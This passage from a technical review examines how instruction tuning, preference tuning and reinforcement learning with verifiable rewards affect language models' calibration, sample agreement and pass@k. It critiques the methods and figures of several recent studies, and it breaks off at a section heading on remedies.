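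A language model can make the adjustment easily only if it can predict its own answers. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it may have to change its first token. It therefore needs to predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer, though it doesn't need to identify the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the model could compute, at each point, how likely it was to end up at its majority answer. It is still a conjecture that training produces such an adjustment.

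The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but perhaps not when they reason step by step. A model often can't predict its answer to a maths problem until it has worked through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of response. For each combination, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to give final answers immediately, in the same proportions as they appeared in the original model's samples. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter could do this accurately, but calibration was poor where it could not, mostly on step-by-step responses.

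The adapter test predicts calibration without an answer key, but it assumes the model was trained with log loss on data resembling the questions. TruthfulQA is a likely exception, because training on text that repeats a misconception would not lower a model's confidence in it.

### Why reward training gives no such guarantee

Log loss grows without limit as a model approaches certainty in a wrong answer, but average reward has no comparable penalty. Suppose a model faces 100 two-option questions that it can't tell apart in difficulty, and its preferred answer is right on 60 of them. If it gives that answer a probability of c, and each right answer earns a reward of 1, its average reward is

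0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

The reward keeps rising until c reaches 1, whereas log loss is lowest at c = 0.6.

The KL penalty in RLHF stops the model from becoming certain, but nothing keeps it calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6, and the penalty's weight β is 0.1. If that answer earns 0.2 more reward on average than the alternative, tuning multiplies its odds by 7.4 and raises its probability to 0.92. Such answers are still right only 60 per cent of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 0.32. DPO aims at the same kind of optimum, so it offers no more protection.

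The calculation applies only to uncertainty that the model can't resolve. If training also teaches it to recognise which answers are right, accuracy rises too. The theory therefore implies only that reward training gives no reason to expect good calibration, not that every tuned model is badly calibrated.

### The main comparison of base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths questions, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples and called for an answer in a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths, step-by-step reasoning.

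For each question, they drew 50 samples at temperature 1. They extracted the final answer from each, using another language model where simple text matching would not work, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. They used the majority answer's share of the samples as the confidence and checked whether that answer was right. They repeated this in more than 650 evaluations, each with up to 10,000 questions, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

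Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. As the theory predicts, calibration differed little between the two formats. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Average overconfidence can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, because confidence can't exceed 1. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models. A newer model may therefore have a smaller calibration error just because it makes fewer mistakes.

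Most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, but one can. It covers three related models: the base model Mistral 7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and that version after DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use log loss and DPO doesn't. It is the most direct evidence here that preference tuning itself can damage the calibration of sampled answers, although it covers only one training recipe and one model size.

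### Where base models are underconfident

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on both maths datasets. On GSM8K, the majority answer was almost always right, but its majority was often weak. If 55 per cent of the samples reach the right answer and the rest scatter across different wrong answers, the voted answer is right but its confidence is only 0.55. A single sample would be right only 55 per cent of the time, so only the voted answer deserves more confidence than that.

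When a model is underconfident on a set of questions, tuning that raises agreement without lowering accuracy improves calibration until confidence matches accuracy. The instruction-tuned models in this study were still underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but they were overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. An average over both sets could look well calibrated because the two errors would partly cancel.

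### How often do all the samples agree?

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 on the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, then counted how often all of a model's samples for a question fell into one group. The table gives the share of questions with only one group and the average number of groups per question.

| Model | Stage | Questions with one group | Mean groups |
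|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Finished assistant | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr 7B | Base (Mistral 7B) | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Qwen3's samples became far more alike, but we can't tell from this comparison which stage was responsible, because Qwen3's developers have not released a version from between the two stages. Liu attributes the effect mainly to DPO, based on the Zephyr results, where the number of questions whose samples all fell into one group rose from three to eight out of 200 after DPO. But supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups about as much as DPO did.

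The Tulu 3 results don't support a general effect of DPO. The average number of groups rose slightly in the last stage, and the difference between the base and finished models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Liu concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe. Other finished assistants also varied. Llama 3.2 3B produced a single group on 5.5 per cent of questions, and Mistral 7B Instruct did so on 1.0 per cent.

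Liu also argues that DPO collapses the variety of responses while leaving much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. In the Zephyr models, average entropy per token fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. The DPO model kept 66 per cent of the base model's token entropy but 86 per cent of its average number of groups. By these measures, tuning narrowed the token probabilities more than the responses.

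### How the grouping method changes the result

Liu's main method compares spelling, not meaning. It groups two responses together if they share at least 40 per cent of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters. "It is legal" and "It is not legal" share 77 per cent, so they would count as the same answer. As with other string comparisons, more uniform wording may explain some of the rise in questions whose responses all fall into one group.

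Other grouping methods gave very different figures for the finished Qwen3 14B:

| Grouping method | Questions | Share with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Each response follows from the other | 200 | 6–9% |
| Shared character pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| Shared character pairs | 790 | 40% |
| Similar embeddings | 790 | 79% |

Liu takes the 79 per cent as a sign that the character method fails to group answers that say the same thing in different words. On 322 of TruthfulQA's 790 questions, the responses formed several groups when compared by spelling but only one when compared by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. For example, all ten responses to a question about eating watermelon seeds said the seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

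The method in the table's first row, which earlier work on semantic entropy also used, is much stricter. Liu argues that it is too strict for long answers, because two responses with the same main point may include different details. In a check of 30 questions with a single embedding group, only 19 per cent of response pairs followed from each other, compared with 9 per cent for 20 questions with several groups, so it is unclear how many of the single groups contain just one answer.

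The embedding results also depend heavily on the embedding model. When grouped by spelling, Mistral 7B Instruct's responses formed a single group on 1.0 per cent of questions. When grouped by embedding on 50 questions, they formed a single group on 78 per cent with one embedding model and 92 per cent with another. The number of groups per question was almost uncorrelated between the two embedding models (0.03). Two good measures of the same variety should rank the questions in a similar order, though Liu regards this result as independent confirmation that the responses are uniform.

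The test of the character method's threshold also has a problem. Raising the similarity needed to join a group can only split groups, so the share of questions with a single group should fall. Liu reports that it rises, from 28 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 to 40 per cent at 0.4 and 55 per cent at 0.5. The figures of 40 and 79 per cent are therefore poor estimates of how often the model gives only one answer. Comparisons between models under one method are more useful, though changes in style still affect them.

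Agreement also depends on response length. On 50 questions, the share for which all of the tuned model's answers fell into a single group by spelling dropped from 32 per cent with a 40-token limit to 10 per cent at 100 tokens and 8 per cent at 200. The base model's share stayed at about zero at all three limits. The models still seem to differ, but the short limit makes the difference look much larger.

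### An AUROC of 0.5 by construction

Liu reports that on single-group questions, sampling-based methods have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting wrong answers. This would be true of any model, because every such question has a semantic entropy of zero, so all the comparisons are ties.

The result means variation among samples can't help on those questions, but it isn't evidence of miscalibration. An agreement rate of 1 would be perfectly calibrated if all the unanimous answers were right, but badly overconfident if half were wrong.

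Average token entropy did slightly better on the single-group questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. Over all 790 questions it scored 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy under the same character-based grouping. Both scores are weak, and both were measured only on the finished model, so they don't show how much tuning changed how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

### Confidence in multiple-choice answers

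Multiple-choice questions avoid the grouping problem because the possible answers are fixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, running the tuned models both with and without the chat template. The table averages the results over the six pairs.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
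|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 2.7 points to ECE. The Brier score also got worse in all six pairs. Since higher accuracy would normally improve that score, the loss of calibration outweighed the accuracy gain.

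ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B without the template, but only from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 70B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but 0.38 is too high for that at Gemma's accuracy of 57 per cent, so the figures probably cover only the top answer. If the tuned models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence without the template was about 0.91, compared with at most 0.74 for the base models. Confidence would then have risen by at least 17 points, while accuracy rose by less than four.

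Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models give an answer higher confidence when it appears to be their own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. The probability the model assigned to the answer being true was 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message. Confidence stated as a percentage was 18 points higher, and confidence stated in words was 27 points higher on an equivalent scale. Because the answer didn't change, this bias can make stated confidence less reliable without affecting agreement among samples.

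### When confidence rises and accuracy does not

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base and instruction-tuned pairs on MMLU and two easier multiple-choice sets, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over the options, on a scale from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. The spread fell in all nine comparisons, and ECE based on the option probabilities rose in all nine. These are the MMLU results, with the base model's figure first:

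| Model | Accuracy | Spread | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 0.044 → 0.213 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.012 → 0.223 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.005 → 0.059 |

The Qwen and Mistral results are close to what pure sharpening of a calibrated model would produce. Confidence rose a great deal while accuracy hardly moved, although the models may have changed some individual answers. Calibration could worsen even when accuracy improved. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's accuracy rose from 57 to 69 per cent, but its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.152.

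The ECE of stated confidence, by contrast, fell in six of the nine comparisons. On ARC-Easy, for instance, Llama was right 82.2 per cent of the time both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49 to 90 per cent. This turned severe underconfidence into mild overconfidence and cut the ECE from 0.330 to 0.085. On the same questions, the ECE of its option probabilities rose slightly, from 0.080 to 0.085.

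In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, by contrast, tuning made stated confidence worse calibrated in every pair. They asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong, while Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. A tendency to approve any answer shown hurts calibration more when most of the answers are wrong.

Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations of each chosen answer. After tuning, explanations of the same answer shared more wording in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, this remained true when they kept only questions that both models answered the same way and compared explanations of equal length. But changes in the variety of explanations didn't consistently track changes in calibration. Similar explanations also don't independently support the answer, because the model chose it before writing them.

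### Evidence that preference tuning adds little harm

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning worsened calibration and RLHF had little further effect. They started from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and measured calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and more passes through the data usually raised it further. Tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, harmed calibration more than tuning on the more varied OpenAssistant conversations, which people wrote. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly raise ECE further, even after three passes.

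The result is a reason not to blame RLHF for every difference between a base model and an assistant. But Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their instruction-tuning tests, LoRA limited the damage to calibration, and further passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001. RLHF that updates all the weights might have harmed calibration more.

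Under Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, training with log loss protects calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and only while the loss on new data is not rising. Instruction tuning uses log loss, but repeated passes through a small set of machine-written answers can break both conditions, so the damage it did need not contradict the theory. In the Mistral comparison, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning did much less harm than DPO. How much each stage contributes evidently depends on the data and on how long training lasts.

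Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to damage calibration by using reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3 8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. Despite the paper's title, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103 after 750 training steps, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

The uncertainty ranges are wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. The starting model also seems to have had instruction tuning already, since it corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before training began. Sahoo's experiment therefore provides little evidence about how calibration changes when a base model is turned into an assistant, but it suggests that a short run of reinforcement learning can leave calibration almost unchanged even when the reward is bad.

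### Which studies measured both agreement and calibration?

| Study | Agreement | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Implied by option probabilities | Base and RLHF models |
| Song and colleagues | Spread of benchmark scores | Not measured |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Majority share of 50 samples | Base, supervised and tuned models |
| Liu | Groups among ten samples | Token entropy in a tuned model only |
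| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Implied by option probabilities | Base and tuned models |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Implied by option probabilities | Base and tuned models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Implied by token probabilities | Base, instruction-tuned and RLHF models |
| Sahoo | Implied by option probabilities | Before and after reinforcement learning |

Only Nakkiran and colleagues measured both agreement among sampled answers and calibration on the same models at different stages of training. Table entries marked "implied" use the probability of the top option as the agreement rate. Agreement across many samples at temperature 1 would approach this probability if the model answered with a letter straight away, but it may not for an assistant that usually explains itself first. None of the eight studies tracked each question's agreement with the greedy answer through preference tuning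 and compared it with accuracy.

The two studies that sampled free-form answers at each stage, by Nakkiran and colleagues and by Liu, both include closely related Zephyr models. Liu found that after DPO, all ten samples fell into one group on only 4 per cent of questions, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that DPO clearly damaged calibration. The checkpoints and questions differ, but together the results suggest that a model can become substantially overconfident while its samples still rarely all agree.

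## Does the same hold for reasoning models and training on checkable answers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) favors correct answers rather than answers raters prefer, so higher agreement between sampled and greedy outputs after training could reflect a gain in accuracy. But the model may have learned little more than to give its already common answers more often. The evidence so far is mixed. RLVR concentrates probability, but it also changes some decisions in ways that sharpening does not reproduce, and accuracy can rise enough to offset the added confidence.

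Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training question, the model samples a group of solutions, and a program scores each final answer 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of solutions that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. These weights depend on whether the answers are correct, whereas tempering would favour whichever answer was already most common. If all eight solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore reinforce only solutions the model already sometimes produces, which is one reason to suspect that it mainly sharpens the distribution.

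### Pass@k and the crossover

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model answers a question correctly in a fraction p of its samples (its pass rate), then pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its questions.

Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 0.2 on each of 100 questions. Its pass@1 is 0.2, its pass@5 is 0.67 and its pass@16 is 0.97. After training, the model always answers 60 of the questions correctly and the other 40 incorrectly, so its pass@k is 0.6 for every k. The trained model scores higher for k up to 4, and the base model overtakes it at k = 5.

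Yue, Chen and colleagues started the current debate in 2025 by reporting this crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They concluded that current RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions its base model could already reach. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table gives their pass@k results, in per cent, for two Qwen3 base models before and after GRPO training.

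| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4B after GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 8B base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8B after GRPO | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Here the base models catch up at 256 samples but do not clearly pull ahead. Some of their successes that appear only after many samples may also be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time.

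Pass@k doesn't measure how wrong answers are distributed, but agreement depends on that distribution. In the 100-question example, the trained model might give the same wrong answer every time on each of the 40 questions it fails. Its agreement rate would then be 1 on every question, and its calibration gap would be +0.4. If its wrong answers to each question were all different, low agreement would identify almost every failure.

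### Pass rates near 0 and 1

Tajwar and colleagues found in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that GRPO does push the pass rates of individual questions towards 0 and 1. They trace the loss of coverage at large k partly to what reinforcement learning maximises. Ordinary reward training maximises the average pass rate, whereas supervised training would maximise the average of its logarithm, which they expand as

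log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail. Average reward corresponds to the first term alone, so a given increase in pass rate counts the same whether success was rare or common. Under the logarithm, doubling a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1.

GRPO gives hard questions a weight between those of the other two, but it also gives extra weight to very easy questions. An improvement at a pass rate of 0.99 counts as much as an equal improvement at 0.01. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to sharpening when the training set contains many easy questions.

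Their alternative, MaxRL, subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides the result by that average rather than by the standard deviation. With more samples per question, it comes closer to maximising the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and tested both on four sets of maths problems. With one sample per problem, MaxRL was about as accurate as GRPO or better. Its pass@k was higher than that of both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons, so rewarding correct answers does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

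MaxRL might also protect calibration. In the earlier example, a model gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right but can't tell which. Its average reward is highest when it is certain, but the average logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer is highest at a confidence of 0.6. Tajwar and colleagues focus on accuracy and pass@k, so this is still a prediction.

### Power sampling

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, sharpening that model directly should produce the same gains without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They used power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses from the power distribution, with an exponent of 4.

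Karan and Du approximate that distribution by repeated rewriting. The sampler generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps either the old version or the new one. It repeats this rewriting step ten times before adding the next block. If the rewrites came from the base model at temperature 1, the sampler would always accept a more probable version. It would accept a less probable one with probability r³, where r is the new version's probability divided by the old one's. For example, it would accept a version half as probable as the old one with probability 1/8. Karan and Du instead draw the rewrites at temperature 0.25 and adjust the acceptance rule to match.

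The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one response per question. The GRPO version trained on maths problems only.

| Method | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
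| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature achieved 67 per cent of GRPO's gain and power sampling achieved 87 per cent, though it generated about nine times as many tokens as a single ordinary response. Power sampling also had higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, lowering the temperature raised accuracy on HumanEval from 21.3 to 58.5 per cent and power sampling raised it to 73.2, while GRPO lowered it to 13.4.

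Power sampling helps much less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and got 9.6 per cent on AIME 2024 and 13.8 per cent on AIME 2025. Greedy decoding scored 16.7 and 13.3 per cent, and the GRPO model scored about 23 per cent on both. Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the RL gain across three models. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured gains against a baseline of sampling at temperature 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat.

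### Training a model to match the sharpened distribution

A poor result from power sampling could mean that the power distribution is a bad target or that the sampler never reaches it. Talwar and colleagues argue in their October 2026 critique that existing samplers do not reach it. With realistic amounts of compute, these samplers mostly keep whichever text is most probable under the base model, and changing the exponent makes little difference.

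Talwar and colleagues checked this by building a cruder search that writes 16 low-temperature responses in parallel. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable responses and replaces the rest with copies of them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0 per cent on MATH500, compared with 70.6 per cent for a recent power sampler and 63.1 per cent for low temperature alone.

They then trained models to match the power distribution, using a KL penalty and a reward based on the original model's log-probability for each response. This training does not use reference answers. Compared with low-temperature sampling, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 75.4 to 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and from 35.1 to 41.0 per cent on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points on MATH500 but did not improve on GPQA.

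Training failed on the only base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which collapsed into very short responses. Sharpening whole responses favours short ones, which tend to have a higher total probability. RLVR often makes responses longer. The GRPO model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained averaged 6,504 tokens per AIME response, twice as many as its base model. This makes it unlikely that RLVR simply raises the probabilities of whole responses to a power, although Talwar and colleagues did not compare their models with any trained by RLVR.

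Their results also complicate the use of pass@k as a test. Sharpening with an exponent of 4 lowered pass@k for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as expected, but an exponent of 1.5 raised it at large k. Sharpening alone can therefore raise or lower pass@k, depending on its strength, so a rise doesn't prove that a model has learned something more.

Sharpening final answers, regardless of the reasoning behind them, comes closer to RLVR than sharpening whole responses. In the AIME results, the most common of 16 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 20 of 120 problems, or 16.7 per cent. A single sample was right 10.0 per cent of the time before GRPO and 19.3 per cent after it, so voting among the base model's answers achieves about 70 per cent of that gain. But voting also raises the GRPO model's accuracy, to 25.8 per cent, so GRPO did more than teach the model to always give the base model's most common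 answer.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by generating each response with both models. The base model samples each token as usual unless the two models, given the same text so far, would choose different next tokens under greedy decoding. In that case, the program inserts the GRPO model's choice.

The base model and the GRPO-trained model disagreed at only about 4 per cent of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from GRPO (95 per cent interval 77 to 109). Each substituted token also affects what the base model writes next, so a few substitutions can change the whole solution.

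Every joint response began with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual opening. Forcing only that first word on the base model raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues then kept the opening and inserted the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed. This local sharpening raised accuracy only to 14.7 per cent, so most of the gain after the opening depends on choosing tokens that the base model ranks below its top choice.

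Tempering next-token probabilities can never change which token ranks first, so GRPO did more than temper them here. The result does not rule out sharpening at other levels, such as over whole responses, which can change which next token ranks first. It also does not show that the base model could never have written these solutions, because the base model assigns some probability to every token.

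Few of the individual changes look like insight. In successful joint responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens changed ordinary wording, and only 2.6 per cent were opening or reflective words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent.

GRPO reduced variety in wording much more than variety in conclusions. Among 16 responses to a problem, the number of distinct openings fell from 15.6 to 3.2, while distinct final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. Measuring agreement by comparing strings would greatly exaggerate the change in answers. The joint responses kept more variety, with 9.7 openings and 8.8 final answers, and reached a pass@256 of 67.5 per cent, against 61.4 per cent for the GRPO model. Most of the accuracy gain is therefore possible without losing as much diversity.

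### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many learned to do so through training on checkable answers (RLVR). A reasoning model and an ordinary model usually also differ in training data and size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, in which reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights.

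Althoubi's September 2026 study took eight samples at temperature 0.6 for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. It tested Qwen3 8B and 32B, each with thinking mode on and off, and four other models, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3. Each Qwen3 model has the same weights in both modes, so comparing the modes measures the effect of writing out reasoning, not the effect of RLVR.

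To measure whether a model repeats its mistakes, Althoubi uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, n_a is the number that give wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the wrong answers. Suppose two of eight samples are right, and the six wrong ones give 40 four times, 20 once and 15 once. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six gave 40 and 0 if all six answers were different. The formula excludes right answers, so a model can't raise its index just by being right more often on a problem.

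The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would go this way about one time in a thousand. They are not fully independent, because they use the same two sets of weights and the same problems. Only six of the ten differences are individually distinguishable from zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten go the same way.

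The index covers only problems with at least two wrong samples, and there are fewer of these with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such problems with reasoning off and 25 with it on, so the table's averages for the two modes cover different sets of problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, which is close to the 0.133 in the full data, so little of the increase comes from the two modes failing on different problems.

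Faulty answer keys are another possible explanation. When a key is wrong, a better reasoner reaches the true answer more reliably, and the benchmark counts it as a repeated mistake. GPQA is known to contain a few doubtful items, but an effect this widespread probably has other causes too.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the 8B model's distinct answers across MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence of concentrated errors, because a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer distinct answers anyway.

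### Why the gain from voting misled

If reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, majority voting should help reasoning models less. This seems to hold on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples added 1.1 points on average for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning.

Althoubi rejects this comparison because the reasoning models had less room to improve. They scored 94.8 to 96.4 per cent with one sample, while the other models scored 84.4 to 90.2 per cent. With reasoning on, voting raised Qwen3 8B's score from 94.8 to 96.4 per cent, which removed 31 per cent of its errors. With reasoning off, voting raised the score from 84.4 to 89.4 per cent, which removed 32 per cent. Averaged over the models, voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16 per cent of the errors for the reasoning models and 9 per cent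 for the others.

Reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which the spread of wrong answers matters. If most samples are right, the vote will be right however the wrong answers are spread. Althoubi counts the problems where fewer than half of the samples are right. Reasoning cut their share from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent on average, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction was only 1.4-fold on GPQA but about five-fold on AIME. This count somewhat overstates how many problems depend on the spread, because it includes problems with no right sample, where the vote is wrong regardless.

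On problems where one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8 per cent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 per cent for the others. The lower rate is consistent with reasoning models' errors being more concentrated, but there were too few such problems to be sure (p = 0.10).

Agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. Outside MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8B model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the 32B model. The drop appears when the benchmarks are pooled, but not on every individual benchmark. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by other signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

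### Calibration during RLVR

Two 2026 studies tracked model confidence during GRPO training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and tested it on five sets of maths problems. They measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the model to state it. They used separate runs for the two measures, so the model's accuracy differs between them.

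| Confidence signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both signals, even though Ma and colleagues describe RLVR as damaging calibration. Their evidence is an error measure restricted to overconfident groups of answers, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. By their definition, this measure is one part of ECE, so it can't exceed ECE. They probably averaged it over the overconfident answers only. If so, those answers became more overconfident while the model's overall calibration improved.

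Ma and colleagues also report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Those figures can't describe the five test sets. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence on those sets was at most 0.80 before training and 0.85 after it. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence rose by about 5 points and its accuracy by 11. Training made the model more confident and better calibrated, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

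The starting model had already been post-trained and was badly overconfident. A base model that is underconfident when it reasons step by step, which this experiment did not test, could respond differently.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) started from base models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but measured only discrimination. For each question, the researchers calculated how often a right response had a higher average log-probability per token than a wrong one. This figure fell steadily during GRPO while accuracy rose. On AIME 2025, it ended at 0.54 for the 7B model, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A model's probabilities can therefore become almost useless for choosing among its responses to a question, whatever happens to its average confidence.

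A model that splits its probability between two correct solutions gets the same reward as one that always gives the same correct solution. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that overconfidence is built into the reward because, without an entropy term, the best policy gives all its probability to a single solution. But nothing in the reward preserves a mix of solutions, and if the two solutions end in the same final answer, the sampled and greedy answers to a training question always agree either way.

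### Remedies that change the training

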